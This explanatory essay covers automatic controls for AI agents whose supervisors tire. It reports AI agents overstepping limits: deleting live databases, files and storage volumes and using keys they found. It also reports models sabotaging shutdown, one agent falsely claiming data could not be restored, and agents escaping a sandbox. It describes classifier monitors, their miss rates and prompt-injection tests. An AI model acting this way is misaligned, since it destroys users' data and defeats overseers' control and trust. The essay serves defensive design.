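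AFRL, the system's developer, also estimates that it can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. That estimate is the developer's own, and a list of rescues doesn't show how often the system failed to act or acted needlessly. Other air forces seem to find the record convincing. The US Navy and Marine Corps are fitting the system to their F/A-18s and admit that it could have prevented several fatal crashes, according to AIAA's *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). In December 2026 Israel's defence ministry ordered a system for its F-16s that takes over even if the pilot is unconscious, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

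The developer can borrow the rule about timing. Her agent should be able to draft a script that deletes a table, test it on a copy and revise it several times without triggering the control. The control should act when the agent is about to run the script on the live database. She also has an advantage over the engineers, because a deletion can nearly always wait while somebody decides what to do next, whereas an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Her control therefore only has to hold the command and needn't carry out a rescue.

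### Dangers that nobody listed

A condition trigger works only if somebody has foreseen the dangerous event and described it precisely enough for a machine to recognise. In 2013 a Spanish express train derailed near Santiago de Compostela after entering a curve at more than twice the speed limit, killing about 80 people. The protection equipment there could stop a train that passed a red signal, but nobody had set it up to enforce the speed limit on that curve.

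The problem is worse with AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take, or all the ways it might fail, because developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions. They conclude that people have to supervise the agents while the agents run. But a tired supervisor may have stopped reading two hours ago, so leaving everything unforeseen to her does not answer the objection.

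A trigger can describe the harm without describing its causes. Pilots fly into the ground because they lose consciousness, become disoriented, fix their attention on a target or have too much to do. Auto GCAS covers all of these cases by checking whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Likewise, the rule "no deletion of a protected table without a backup from the past hour" applies whether the agent misread its instructions, followed a malicious web page or ran a faulty script. A developer can probably list the ten worst things that could happen to her database, but she can't list every way an agent could go wrong.

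Even a good list of harms has gaps. Auto GCAS does not prevent collisions between aircraft, which AFRL puts at about 24% of F-16 losses. People had foreseen this danger. AFRL had a combined system ready in 2017 and demonstrated it in flight, but could not deploy it because the aircraft lacked a suitable data link to share their positions. The ground can be mapped in advance, but another aircraft's position must be measured continuously. Similarly, an agent's software can more easily check whether a backup exists than whether an email address belongs to the person the supervisor meant.

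The developer could instead list what the agent may do and hold everything else. She would not need to imagine any dangers, but the control would stop every harmless action she forgot to list, which could be most of them on an unfamiliar task. Limits on time and quantity require even less foresight, because she can set them without knowing what the agent will do.

### Limits on time and quantity

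Suppose the developer allows the agent to delete at most 1,000 rows of data a day, and restoring a row costs $5. Deleted rows can then cost her no more than $5,000 before the agent stops, even if nobody anticipated what went wrong. A limit of 500 rows would halve the maximum loss but interrupt more legitimate work. Suppose also that the agent has legitimately needed to delete more than 1,000 rows on 2% of past days and more than 500 on 15%, and that each interruption costs $500. Interruptions would then cost an average of $10 a day under the higher limit and $75 under the lower one. The lower limit saves at most $2,500 when something goes wrong, so it is worth the extra $65 a day only if that happens on more than about one day in 38.

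A limit should count something close to the harm itself, such as rows deleted, money spent or messages sent to people outside the company. Limits on the number of steps are common because steps are easy to count, and they work well against an agent stuck in a loop and running up a bill. But a limit of 100 steps won't protect the customer table if the agent deletes it at step three. Some harms, such as leaking a password, have no useful unit because they are complete the first time they happen.

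Permissions can also expire after a set time. The agent's right to change the live database might end at noon unless the developer renews it, so if the developer forgets about it, the agent loses the permission instead of keeping it. Hospitals face a similar problem with urinary catheters, which cause more infections the longer they stay in. Doctors often leave a catheter in because they do not know it is there. In a survey at American hospitals that Sanjay Saint and colleagues published in 2000, doctors were unaware of the catheter in 28% of the patients who had one.

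In 2008 Mark Loeb and colleagues reported a randomised trial of stop orders for urinary catheters with 692 patients in three Canadian hospitals. For half of the patients, a standing order told nurses to remove the catheter once the patient no longer met set criteria, without waiting for a doctor to decide. Those patients spent on average 1.69 fewer days with a catheter they did not need. Nurses had to put catheters back at about the same rate in both groups, so few of the removals seem to have been mistakes. But urinary infections were almost as common with the stop orders (19%) as without them (20%). In a 2010 review, Jennifer Meddings and colleagues found that infections fell by about half, but they pooled stop orders with simple reminders, and many of the studies only compared a hospital before and after the change. There is therefore a strong case that automatic expiry ends things people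 forget to end, but a weaker one that it prevents the harm that follows.

Under the stop orders, a nurse checked the criteria with the patient in front of her. A supervisor could easily lose that check. If the agent's permission lapses at noon and a box appears with a button marked "renew", the developer will soon press it as automatically as she presses "allow". If the agent has a limit of 100 steps and a harmless job needs 350, she will see that box three times. Renewal should require something she can't provide automatically, such as an updated count of the rows left to delete, or it should wait until the next morning.

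The same kind of limit can apply to the supervisor. The software might stop the agent after she has answered fifty prompts, or at four o'clock, until someone else takes over. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and shared shifts. These do not depend on the supervisor's judgement, so they still work as it declines. Medical trials of shorter shifts have had mixed results. In a 2004 trial by Christopher Landrigan and colleagues, junior doctors in intensive care made about a third more serious errors on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more than on one with shorter shifts. In a trial the same group published in 2020, covering six children's intensive care units, doctors made more errors on the shorter shifts. They also had more patients each, and the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for that. A company that halves its supervisors' shifts but doubles the number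 of agents each one watches should not expect much improvement. Even fresh supervisors miss a great deal, so limits on shifts are best used alongside controls on the agent.

### Checking at random

Random audits are less predictable than time limits and can catch problems that no written condition covers. The software randomly selects some of the agent's actions for a careful check by someone other than the supervisor, either before or after they are carried out. If everyone knows the audit rate in advance, this can deter a person who would otherwise exploit the supervisor's inattention, as in the inspection game. In Benjamin Olken's 2007 field experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money, raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to certainty reduced the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points.

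An agent that does not respond to audits still leaves a trail for them to find. If the software selects each action with probability q and the auditor recognises harm with probability h, the chance of catching at least one of k harmful actions is

1 − (1 − qh)ᵏ.

If an auditor who never misses an error checks a random 5% of actions, she has a 5% chance of catching a single bad deletion and a 95% chance of catching, at least once, a mistake that the agent repeats on sixty tables. If the auditor instead misses half the errors she checks, those chances fall to 2.5% and 78%. Random audits are therefore a poor defence against a single disaster but good for finding a small error that keeps recurring, which a supervisor is also likely to have approved many times.

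The draw has to be truly random, because people who choose "at random" tend to choose what is quick to read. The auditor also has to check more than the agent's summary of its work, or she will miss whatever the summary leaves out. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing such summaries with the raw log of what the agent did. The developer should not be the auditor at half past four, for the same reasons she should not be the only one approving commands.

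### Combining triggers

Because these triggers fail for different reasons, one can work when another fails. The Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005), issued nearly three years after Waterfall, includes an arrangement combining a dead man's control with a vigilance system and a train stop, a trackside device that brakes a train passing a signal at danger. Combining triggers helps only if they do not share a weakness. A pause after ten idle minutes and an approval prompt both treat a click as proof of attention, so using them together does little to counter drift. The developer would do better to hold deletions without a recent backup, cap the number of rows the agent can delete in a day, and have a colleague audit 5% of its other actions the next morning.

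| Trigger | What defeats it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Presence, such as a pause after ten idle minutes | Anything that imitates presence, including a supervisor who clicks without reading | Agents left running after the supervisor has gone home or fallen asleep |
| A simple response, such as pressing a button | Reflex, especially when the signal is frequent and always looks the same | Confirming that someone is awake when signals are rare |
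| Recording one's own view first | Guessing, copying from the agent's plan, and frequent use | A few important actions on which the supervisor has a clear view |
| Condition of the system, such as a missing backup | Dangers that nobody listed or that software cannot measure | Severe harms that are easy to define |
| Time or quantity, such as a daily cap on deleted rows | A single very harmful action within the limit, and renewal by reflex | Runaway work, forgotten permissions and unforeseen failures whose damage builds up |
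| Chance, such as an audit of 5% of actions | Rare, irreversible harm, and careless auditors | Repeated small errors, and people who learn when supervisors stop looking |

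## Building preset controls around an AI agent

Whatever trigger the developer chooses, something has to stop the agent when the trigger fires. She could write her rule into the agent's instructions, such as "never delete a table without a recent backup", or set up the database to block such a deletion. The instruction takes a minute to write and usually works, but it depends on the agent following it, and several people who relied on instructions have lost data.

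### Instructions that failed

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the programming platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, but the agent deleted the app's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). According to SaaStr's account, Lemkin had given eleven warnings in capital letters, and the agent ran the destructive commands after some database queries came back empty.

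The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, because Replit had no way to enforce one. The app also kept test and live data in one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", according to Dhaka Stream. Within days he announced separate databases, with the agent restricted to the test one by default. With that default, an agent that ignores a freeze can ruin only test data.

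The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that nobody could undo the deletion. Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, as The Stack pointed out, and Lemkin did get his data back. A supervisor should find out how to restore her data before the work starts rather than rely on the agent's account afterwards.

The second case involves Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version to make room, and her instruction was lost. The agent started deleting emails. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she sent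 it four messages from her phone, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on until she ran to her computer.

This account is based on Yue's posts and screenshot, and she was not certain of the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed something.

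According to PC Gamer, someone on X replied that the single word "stop" would have ended the run, although Yue would have had to repeat it for each queued task. OpenClaw (2026) then added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. The agent still halted only if the phrase was the whole message, so another of Yue's messages, "Stop don't do anything", might still not work.

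Read-only access to the inbox would have saved Yue's emails. The agent could still have suggested what to delete, but it could not have deleted anything, and compacting the conversation would not have changed its access. A more alert supervisor would not have saved the emails, because Yue was already awake, watching and trying to intervene.

Experiments also show that agents do not reliably obey an order to stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt machines, describes more than 100,000 trials that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran on 13 AI models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that rank above a user's messages. The tests were artificial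 and do not show how often this happens in ordinary work. Perez also mentions the opposite failure, in which an agent shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

When a model "sends an email", it only produces a request. As Perez explains, an ordinary program then carries out the request using its own passwords and keys. Whoever controls the program or the keys can stop the agent regardless of what the model produces, so preset controls belong in the program or on the keys.

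The simplest control is to give the agent only the credentials its task requires, a principle called least privilege. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists it first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It can be hard to follow because a key may grant more access than its owner realizes. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, describes such a case in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. In April 2026 an agent was doing a routine task in a PocketOS test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a key, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the volume in nine seconds. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses and did not know that it could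 also delete live data.

The developer should therefore test what each key can do, and keep powerful keys off any machine where the agent can read files. Backups should also be somewhere the agent can't delete them. PocketOS's recent backups were in the volume that the agent deleted, so they were lost too, although Railway later recovered the data. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions outside Claude's reach.

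A sandbox is a closed environment that keeps an agent away from the rest of the computer or network. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new ability needs configuring and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Giving the agent a separate copy of the files does not guarantee that the originals are safe. Cross describes a case from September 2026 in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds, although it had been told to change only a test copy. A directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead into another, had obscured where the copy ended.

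Capable agents can also break out of a sandbox. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent moving customer records has much less reason to try this, but the incident is a good reason to use more than one layer of control.

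Fixed rules allow or deny particular actions. They are quick and predictable, but a rule that matches the wording of a command is easy to bypass by accident. If the developer blocks the usual command for deleting a table, the agent can still write and run a script that deletes it. PocketOS's agent used a general-purpose tool for sending web requests, which few people would think to block. A rule set in the database itself is more reliable because all access to the data goes through the database.

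Even a provider's own safeguards can miss a route that an agent can use. Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API, the interface that software uses, deleted them immediately. In Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab writes that the agent "just skipped past" the safeguards by using the API.

### Limits and expiry dates

Step and spending limits guard against loops, which can be expensive. Ye and Tan's *Agent Contracts* cites a news report of two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Ye and Tan distinguish soft enforcement, which tells the agent how much of its budget remains, from hard enforcement, in which separate software tracks the agent's usage and halts it at the limit. Soft enforcement is unreliable because models often exceed tight budgets that are only stated in their instructions.

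Ye and Tan had agents solve 70 programming problems under two conditions. In the first, the agents had a limit of 50,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and three rounds of revision, with reminders of how much they had left. In the second, they had six rounds and no token limit. Average token use was 90% lower in the first condition. The success rate was 52.9% in the first condition and 60.0% in the second, but with only 70 problems, that difference could be either chance or a real drop in performance. The experiment does not separate the effect of the limits from that of the reminders.

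Spending can also exceed a hard limit, because the software can measure the cost of a call to the model only after the call has finished. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. If the developer can't afford more than $50 and one call can cost up to $4, the software shouldn't start a new call once spending passes $46.

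Time limits do little to limit fast damage. The agent that deleted 48,000 files was removing about 466 a second, so a one-minute limit would still have let it delete nearly 28,000. A limit of 100 deletions would have stopped it in about a fifth of a second.

Credentials can also have limits. Railway (2026) describes the key in the PocketOS case as long-lived and valid for the whole account. According to daily.dev, Railway's newer connection for agents uses short-lived keys with narrower permissions. If someone finds an expired key in a forgotten file, they can't use it.

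### A second model as judge

None of these layers can check whether the developer wanted a particular deletion, so several companies now use a second AI model to evaluate each action before it runs. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example.

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately, and so do actions the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends any rule so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because version control lets the user review them later. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder, goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

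The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It removes the files and pages because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. A separate check scans that material before the agent reads it. Without the explanations, files and pages, the classifier can't check whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up the name or invented it.

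The classifier works in two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons at length about the same material. It checks the action against more than twenty blocking rules, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user has authorised. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised. For example, if the developer says "clean up old branches", the agent may not delete branches on the shared server, because she may have meant only those on her own machine.

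Anthropic has since added hard denies, which are actions the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. They include sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Companies can add their own hard denies. These suit a tired supervisor because she can't lift them with one absent-minded click.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and prompts the user. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the run.

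### How often the judge is wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the two stages together.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Actions from employees' ordinary work (10,000): share wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real "overeager" actions, which went beyond what the user wanted (52): share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data (1,000): share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

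The second stage removes about 95% of the false stops but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. If one deletion in a thousand is harmful and a false stop costs $20, as assumed earlier, the first stage alone would be the better control when a harmful deletion costs more than about $15,600. For a table worth $50,000, the developer should therefore want something stricter than auto mode's usual balance, such as a hard deny or a rule in the database.

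In most of the missed actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the deletion or risky change but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it took the instruction "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions but has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. More precise instructions from the supervisor should help, which is another reason to write them in the morning, when the supervisor is rested.

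In the August 2026 experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands, compared with 83% of the overeager actions in March. The difference doesn't establish that auto mode improved, because the two tests measured different things. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the overeager actions came from agents that were trying to help, and many were close to something the user had asked for. Anthropic also strengthened the classifier during 2026. The March test had only 52 cases, and if the classifier missed nine of them, its true miss rate on such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, a range that includes the 11% from August. Those 52 cases were also ones that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

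For the developer's $50,000 table, the lower figure reduces the benefit of the control from $42 to $39 per deletion, which doesn't change her decision.

Evidence from real use is more limited. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

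False stops also add up over a session. At a rate of 0.4% per harmless action, a session with 90 such actions has about a 30% chance of at least one false stop. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". False stops alone would produce that figure if those sessions averaged 26 actions each.

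### Judging an action or delaying it

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an Auto-review mode. The available figures come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attacks ten times each. Every attack hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and no review, and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The test is therefore better evidence for Auto-review than for auto mode, which had very few successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

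After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay on deletions to its programming interface. The delay applies to every deletion, so enforcing it doesn't require judging what the user wanted, and it hardly slows legitimate work. It also applies to people who find it inconvenient. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a support thread, a customer asks Railway to remove a volume at once, and the support bot replies that nobody on the staff can shorten the wait.

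The delay works only if someone notices the harm in time and can reverse it. If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the deadline for recovering it is 4 p.m. on Sunday, when there may be nobody at work. The developer could use a delay like Railway's for deletions and a classifier for actions she can't undo.

### After the agent stops

A control can work as designed and still leave the decision to someone poorly placed to make it. When auto mode reaches its limit of three blocks in a row or twenty in total, it asks the supervisor to approve actions herself. At the published rate of false stops, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to be blocked twenty times, so reaching the limit suggests that something is wrong with the agent or that the rules don't fit the job. The supervisor may be somewhat fresher than if she had been answering prompts all day, and the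 sudden change may get her attention. But she has followed hours of work only loosely, and she now has to judge the commands of an agent that has been blocked repeatedly.

Unattended runs are handled more safely because the software ends them. The developer can get the same protection by starting the afternoon's work as an unattended run or by having the software hold blocked actions for a colleague to review in the morning.

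Letting the agent try again after each block also adds risk. Suppose it makes three attempts at something harmful, each by a different route, and the classifier has an 83% chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Real attempts probably resemble one another, so a classifier that catches the first is more likely to catch the rest. Agents usually find a safe alternative after a block, so it is sensible to let them look for one in most work. For the few actions that could destroy the company's data, the first block should end the run.

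### Stopping when the work is half done

Holding a single deletion overnight is usually harmless, but halting a whole job may not be. A safe state is the condition a control leaves the agent in, chosen so that waiting does no harm. Chemical plants need one because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control, and cutting the power abruptly can cause the release operators want to prevent. Perez explains that engineers therefore plan the order of a shutdown in advance. A halted AI agent presents a similar problem because it leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent.

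Suppose a control stops the developer's migration on Friday afternoon with 600,000 of a million customer records copied. If the old database is still serving every customer, the company can wait until Monday. If the agent has already moved some customers to the new database, orders will go into both databases all weekend, and a copying job the agent scheduled for midnight may overwrite some of them.

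She can avoid most of this when she sets up the job. The old database should stay in use until a rested person makes one final switch. The agent should copy records in batches that the database either completes or cancels as a whole. When a trigger fires, software outside the agent should refuse new actions, let the database complete or cancel the current batch, cancel anything scheduled, and then withdraw the agent's credentials. Withdrawing them first might leave a batch half written. The software should also save a record of the last completed batch.

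Some dangers don't leave time for an orderly stop. Standards for industrial machinery distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to rest before cutting it. If an agent is sending customer data to an outside address, the software should cut the agent's access at once, even if that leaves a half-finished migration for someone to clean up later.

The control itself may also fail. In many industrial plants, losing power or a signal moves the process towards its safe state. Similarly, if the software that checks deletions crashes, the database should refuse deletions until that software is working again.

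### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14(4)(e), the person overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but a coding agent that moves customer records usually would not.

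Under the Act as passed in 2024, this would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for most of them, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards were not ready. A company with such a system needs to check which date is now in force.

The Act requires the provider to build in the ability to stop the system, and the company using the system to ensure that someone oversees it. Perez argues that this leaves the hardest questions open, because the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may start again. Other laws don't specify this either. Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam contain binding requirements about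 stopping.

He also used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody and nothing stopped the system. That figure probably overstates the problem, because a stop that prevents all harm seldom produces an incident to record. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, the technical means were usually missing in cases involving agents, and the legal authority was usually missing in cases of harms such as fraud and deepfakes.

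Perez's most relevant argument for a tired supervisor is that some stops should involve no human. Legal oversight, he writes, "requires a human where the human is the weakest link", but the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and only then calls someone. In aviation, for example, pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when their approach to the runway is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such cases.

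Publicity may make people more likely to use a stop button when anyone can see the danger. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston spent more than twenty minutes walking past a man caught in an escalator without pressing the button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped someone in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two cases prove little, and the supervisor of an agent often can't see the danger without reading a command closely.

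Article 14 requires that a person be able to stop the system, and a company could add an automatic stop without removing that ability. It would still have to decide who may restart the agent, and it should not choose whoever was supervising when the agent stopped.

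## Preventing a tired supervisor from switching the controls off

The supervisor is often the person with the most reason to switch off a preset control. Some Sydney train drivers used a flagstick to defeat their safety pedal, and users of coding agents can switch off a control with a click.

Anthropic has published figures on how far Claude Code's users had relaxed its permission checks by June 2026. Of active command-line users, 49.5% had added a rule that let some shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a script can do nearly anything a command can. If both figures are shares of all users, as they seem to be, nearly everyone who added a rule allowed almost anything to run. The share was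 growing by about one percentage point a week. In addition, 62% had at some time bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

These figures don't show that the users were tired. Anthropic doesn't report when in a session people relaxed the checks, and someone running an agent on a disposable machine may have good reason to bypass them. The 62% also includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" on a harmless command.

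Clicking "don't ask again" when tired can do more damage than a careless approval because it lasts. It reverses precommitment, since a decision the developer makes when tired binds her when she is rested. If she approves one command without reading it, she risks only the harm that command can do, but clicking "don't ask again" may also remove prompts that she would have read carefully the next morning.

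Needless interruptions delay work and encourage people to switch controls off. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Suppose each needless interruption has a 1% chance of leading a developer to switch a control off for good. With ninety needless prompts a day, there is about a 60% chance that she switches it off on the first day. If the control instead wrongly blocked 0.4% of ninety daily actions, it would last about 280 working days on average.

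### A safety rule that pilots ignore

Pilots must abandon an unstable approach, for instance one that is too fast, and climb away for another attempt (a go-around). This rule is much like a preset control, except that the pilots have to carry it out themselves. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) say that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews go around in only about 3% of those cases.

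Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent about half of all accidents, though they admit the studies behind this are somewhat subjective. Their project surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why crews don't go around. Pilots did not think the criteria were realistic, and Blajev and Curtis partly agree, since the Foundation's guidelines may have called for go-arounds when the risk of landing was very low. Crews also reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Most crews who continue presumably land safely, so they come to see the rule as unnecessary.

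Airline managers were no stricter. Only 19% of those who opened the managers' shorter survey completed it, compared with 34% of pilots. Blajev and Curtis took this as a first sign that managers were not engaged with the problem.

They recommend criteria that pilots can take seriously, and following up without punishment whenever a crew continues to an unstable landing. They also think automated alerts could be the most effective single improvement. Similarly, if a rule keeps holding harmless deletions, the developer should rewrite it one morning, before she gets used to working around it. She has one advantage over pilots, who must act to follow the go-around rule, because a preset control holds the deletion unless someone releases it.

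### Who agrees to be bound

Economists have run field trials to see whether people accept a commitment device when offered one, and whether it helps them. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a trial in which a rural bank in the southern Philippines offered 710 current and former clients an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so clients gained nothing from it except the restriction. Of these clients, 202 (28.4%) opened one. Over a year, average savings among everyone offered the account, including those who declined, rose by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

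The clients who accepted often preferred weak devices. The bank sold 167 of them a locked money box and kept the key, but the box was easy to break open. Only two set up automatic transfers into the account, partly because many clients rarely used the accounts the money would have come from.

*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) tested a more demanding account with another bank in the same region. Clients had to deposit a fixed sum every week or two and chose their own penalty for failing, to be paid to charity. About 27% of those offered the account accepted. The offer raised average bank savings by 429 pesos (about $10), roughly three times the effect of an account that only restricted withdrawals. But 55% of the people who opened an account defaulted and lost 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after the account was opened, so few of the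 defaulters had gained anything from it.

Most clients either stopped at once or completed their plan. John takes this as evidence against simple bad luck. He suggests that many clients underestimated their problem and chose penalties too small to change their behaviour.

The earlier example of the developer who plans to read an agent's changes tomorrow shows how this happens. The reading will take 9 units of effort, and the repair work it saves will count as only 8, because she gives the future two thirds of its proper weight. To make her read the changes, the penalty for skipping them must therefore be at least 1. If she believes she gives the future 0.7 of its proper weight, she expects the saving to count as 8.4 and thinks a penalty of 0.6 will be enough. She will then skip the reading and pay the penalty. She might avoid this by choosing a huge penalty, but in John's model that is risky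 because an accident, such as a loss of income, could force her to pay it.

By John's measures, people who better understood their own inconsistency were less likely to open the account, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less. Some of the results John collected from other trials appear below.

| Commitment | Share who accepted | Share of those who followed through |
|---|---|---|
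| Savings locked until a chosen date or amount (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | 50% made any deposit after the first |
| Fixed savings instalments with a self-chosen penalty (John) | 27% | 45% |
| Savings forfeited after a failed nicotine test | 11% | 34% |
| Money lost after 14 days without a visit to the gym | 12% | 63% |
| Prepaid doctor's visits for high blood pressure | 14% | 34% attended at least one |
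| Halved daily pay for missing a data-entry target | 36% | 97% |
| Harvest income paid automatically into a locked account | 5.5% | Automatic |
| A tempting story made unavailable during a tedious task | 38% when free | Automatic |

Acceptance is usually about 10% to 30%, and in several of these trials most people who accepted did not follow through. The data-entry workers are an exception, and John points out that the experimenters had set high stakes and the workers chose cautious targets. Nobody could fail in the last two rows because the arrangement removed an option instead of penalizing it.

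Agreeing to a commitment is weak evidence that it suits the person. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues report that about half of the people who accepted contracts to visit the gym more often also accepted contracts to visit it less often. Some of them probably agreed to whatever the researchers offered. Making people more aware of their own inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts, so training supervisors about drift may not persuade them to volunteer for stricter limits.

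If a company makes preset controls optional, it should therefore expect most supervisors not to use them and many of the rest to set limits that are too weak. It can set a minimum for everyone, but the minimum has to be strong enough to work. In John's model, a compulsory minimum penalty that is too small makes people worse off, because they still break the plan and pay a larger penalty. A second "Are you sure?" box can fail in the same way, by adding a click to every action while stopping hardly anyone. The developer should follow the data-entry workers' example and choose a modest target that is strictly enforced. A hold on ten tables that she can't release herself is likely to work better than a promise to read all ninety commands.

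Where a company puts the switch also matters. Bryan and colleagues discuss a theory in which cues in a person's surroundings set off lapses. Under this theory, someone who overspends at the mall may do better to avoid the mall than to commit to a budget. A "don't ask again" button next to "allow" is such a cue, and it appears when the supervisor most wants the prompts to end. A company could remove the button and keep the setting in a file that only an administrator can edit.

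The trials mostly concern temptation over weeks or months, and several took place among people on low incomes, so the percentages do not apply to tired supervisors. The mistake in John's trial probably does apply, because a developer who sets her limits at nine has to predict how she will behave at half past four and has little feedback to correct her if she is too optimistic.

### When a control blocks something necessary

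Commitments work best when people cannot escape them, which is an argument for removing every way out. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) removed almost every way out in a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals. Taking the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely. The hospitals' ordering software warned doctors about dangerous combinations, but so often that they tended to ignore the warnings.

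The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to a new alert, which they called a "nearly hard stop", or to the usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened. According to Penn Medicine, the new alert blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. After 57.2% of the new alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the other group.

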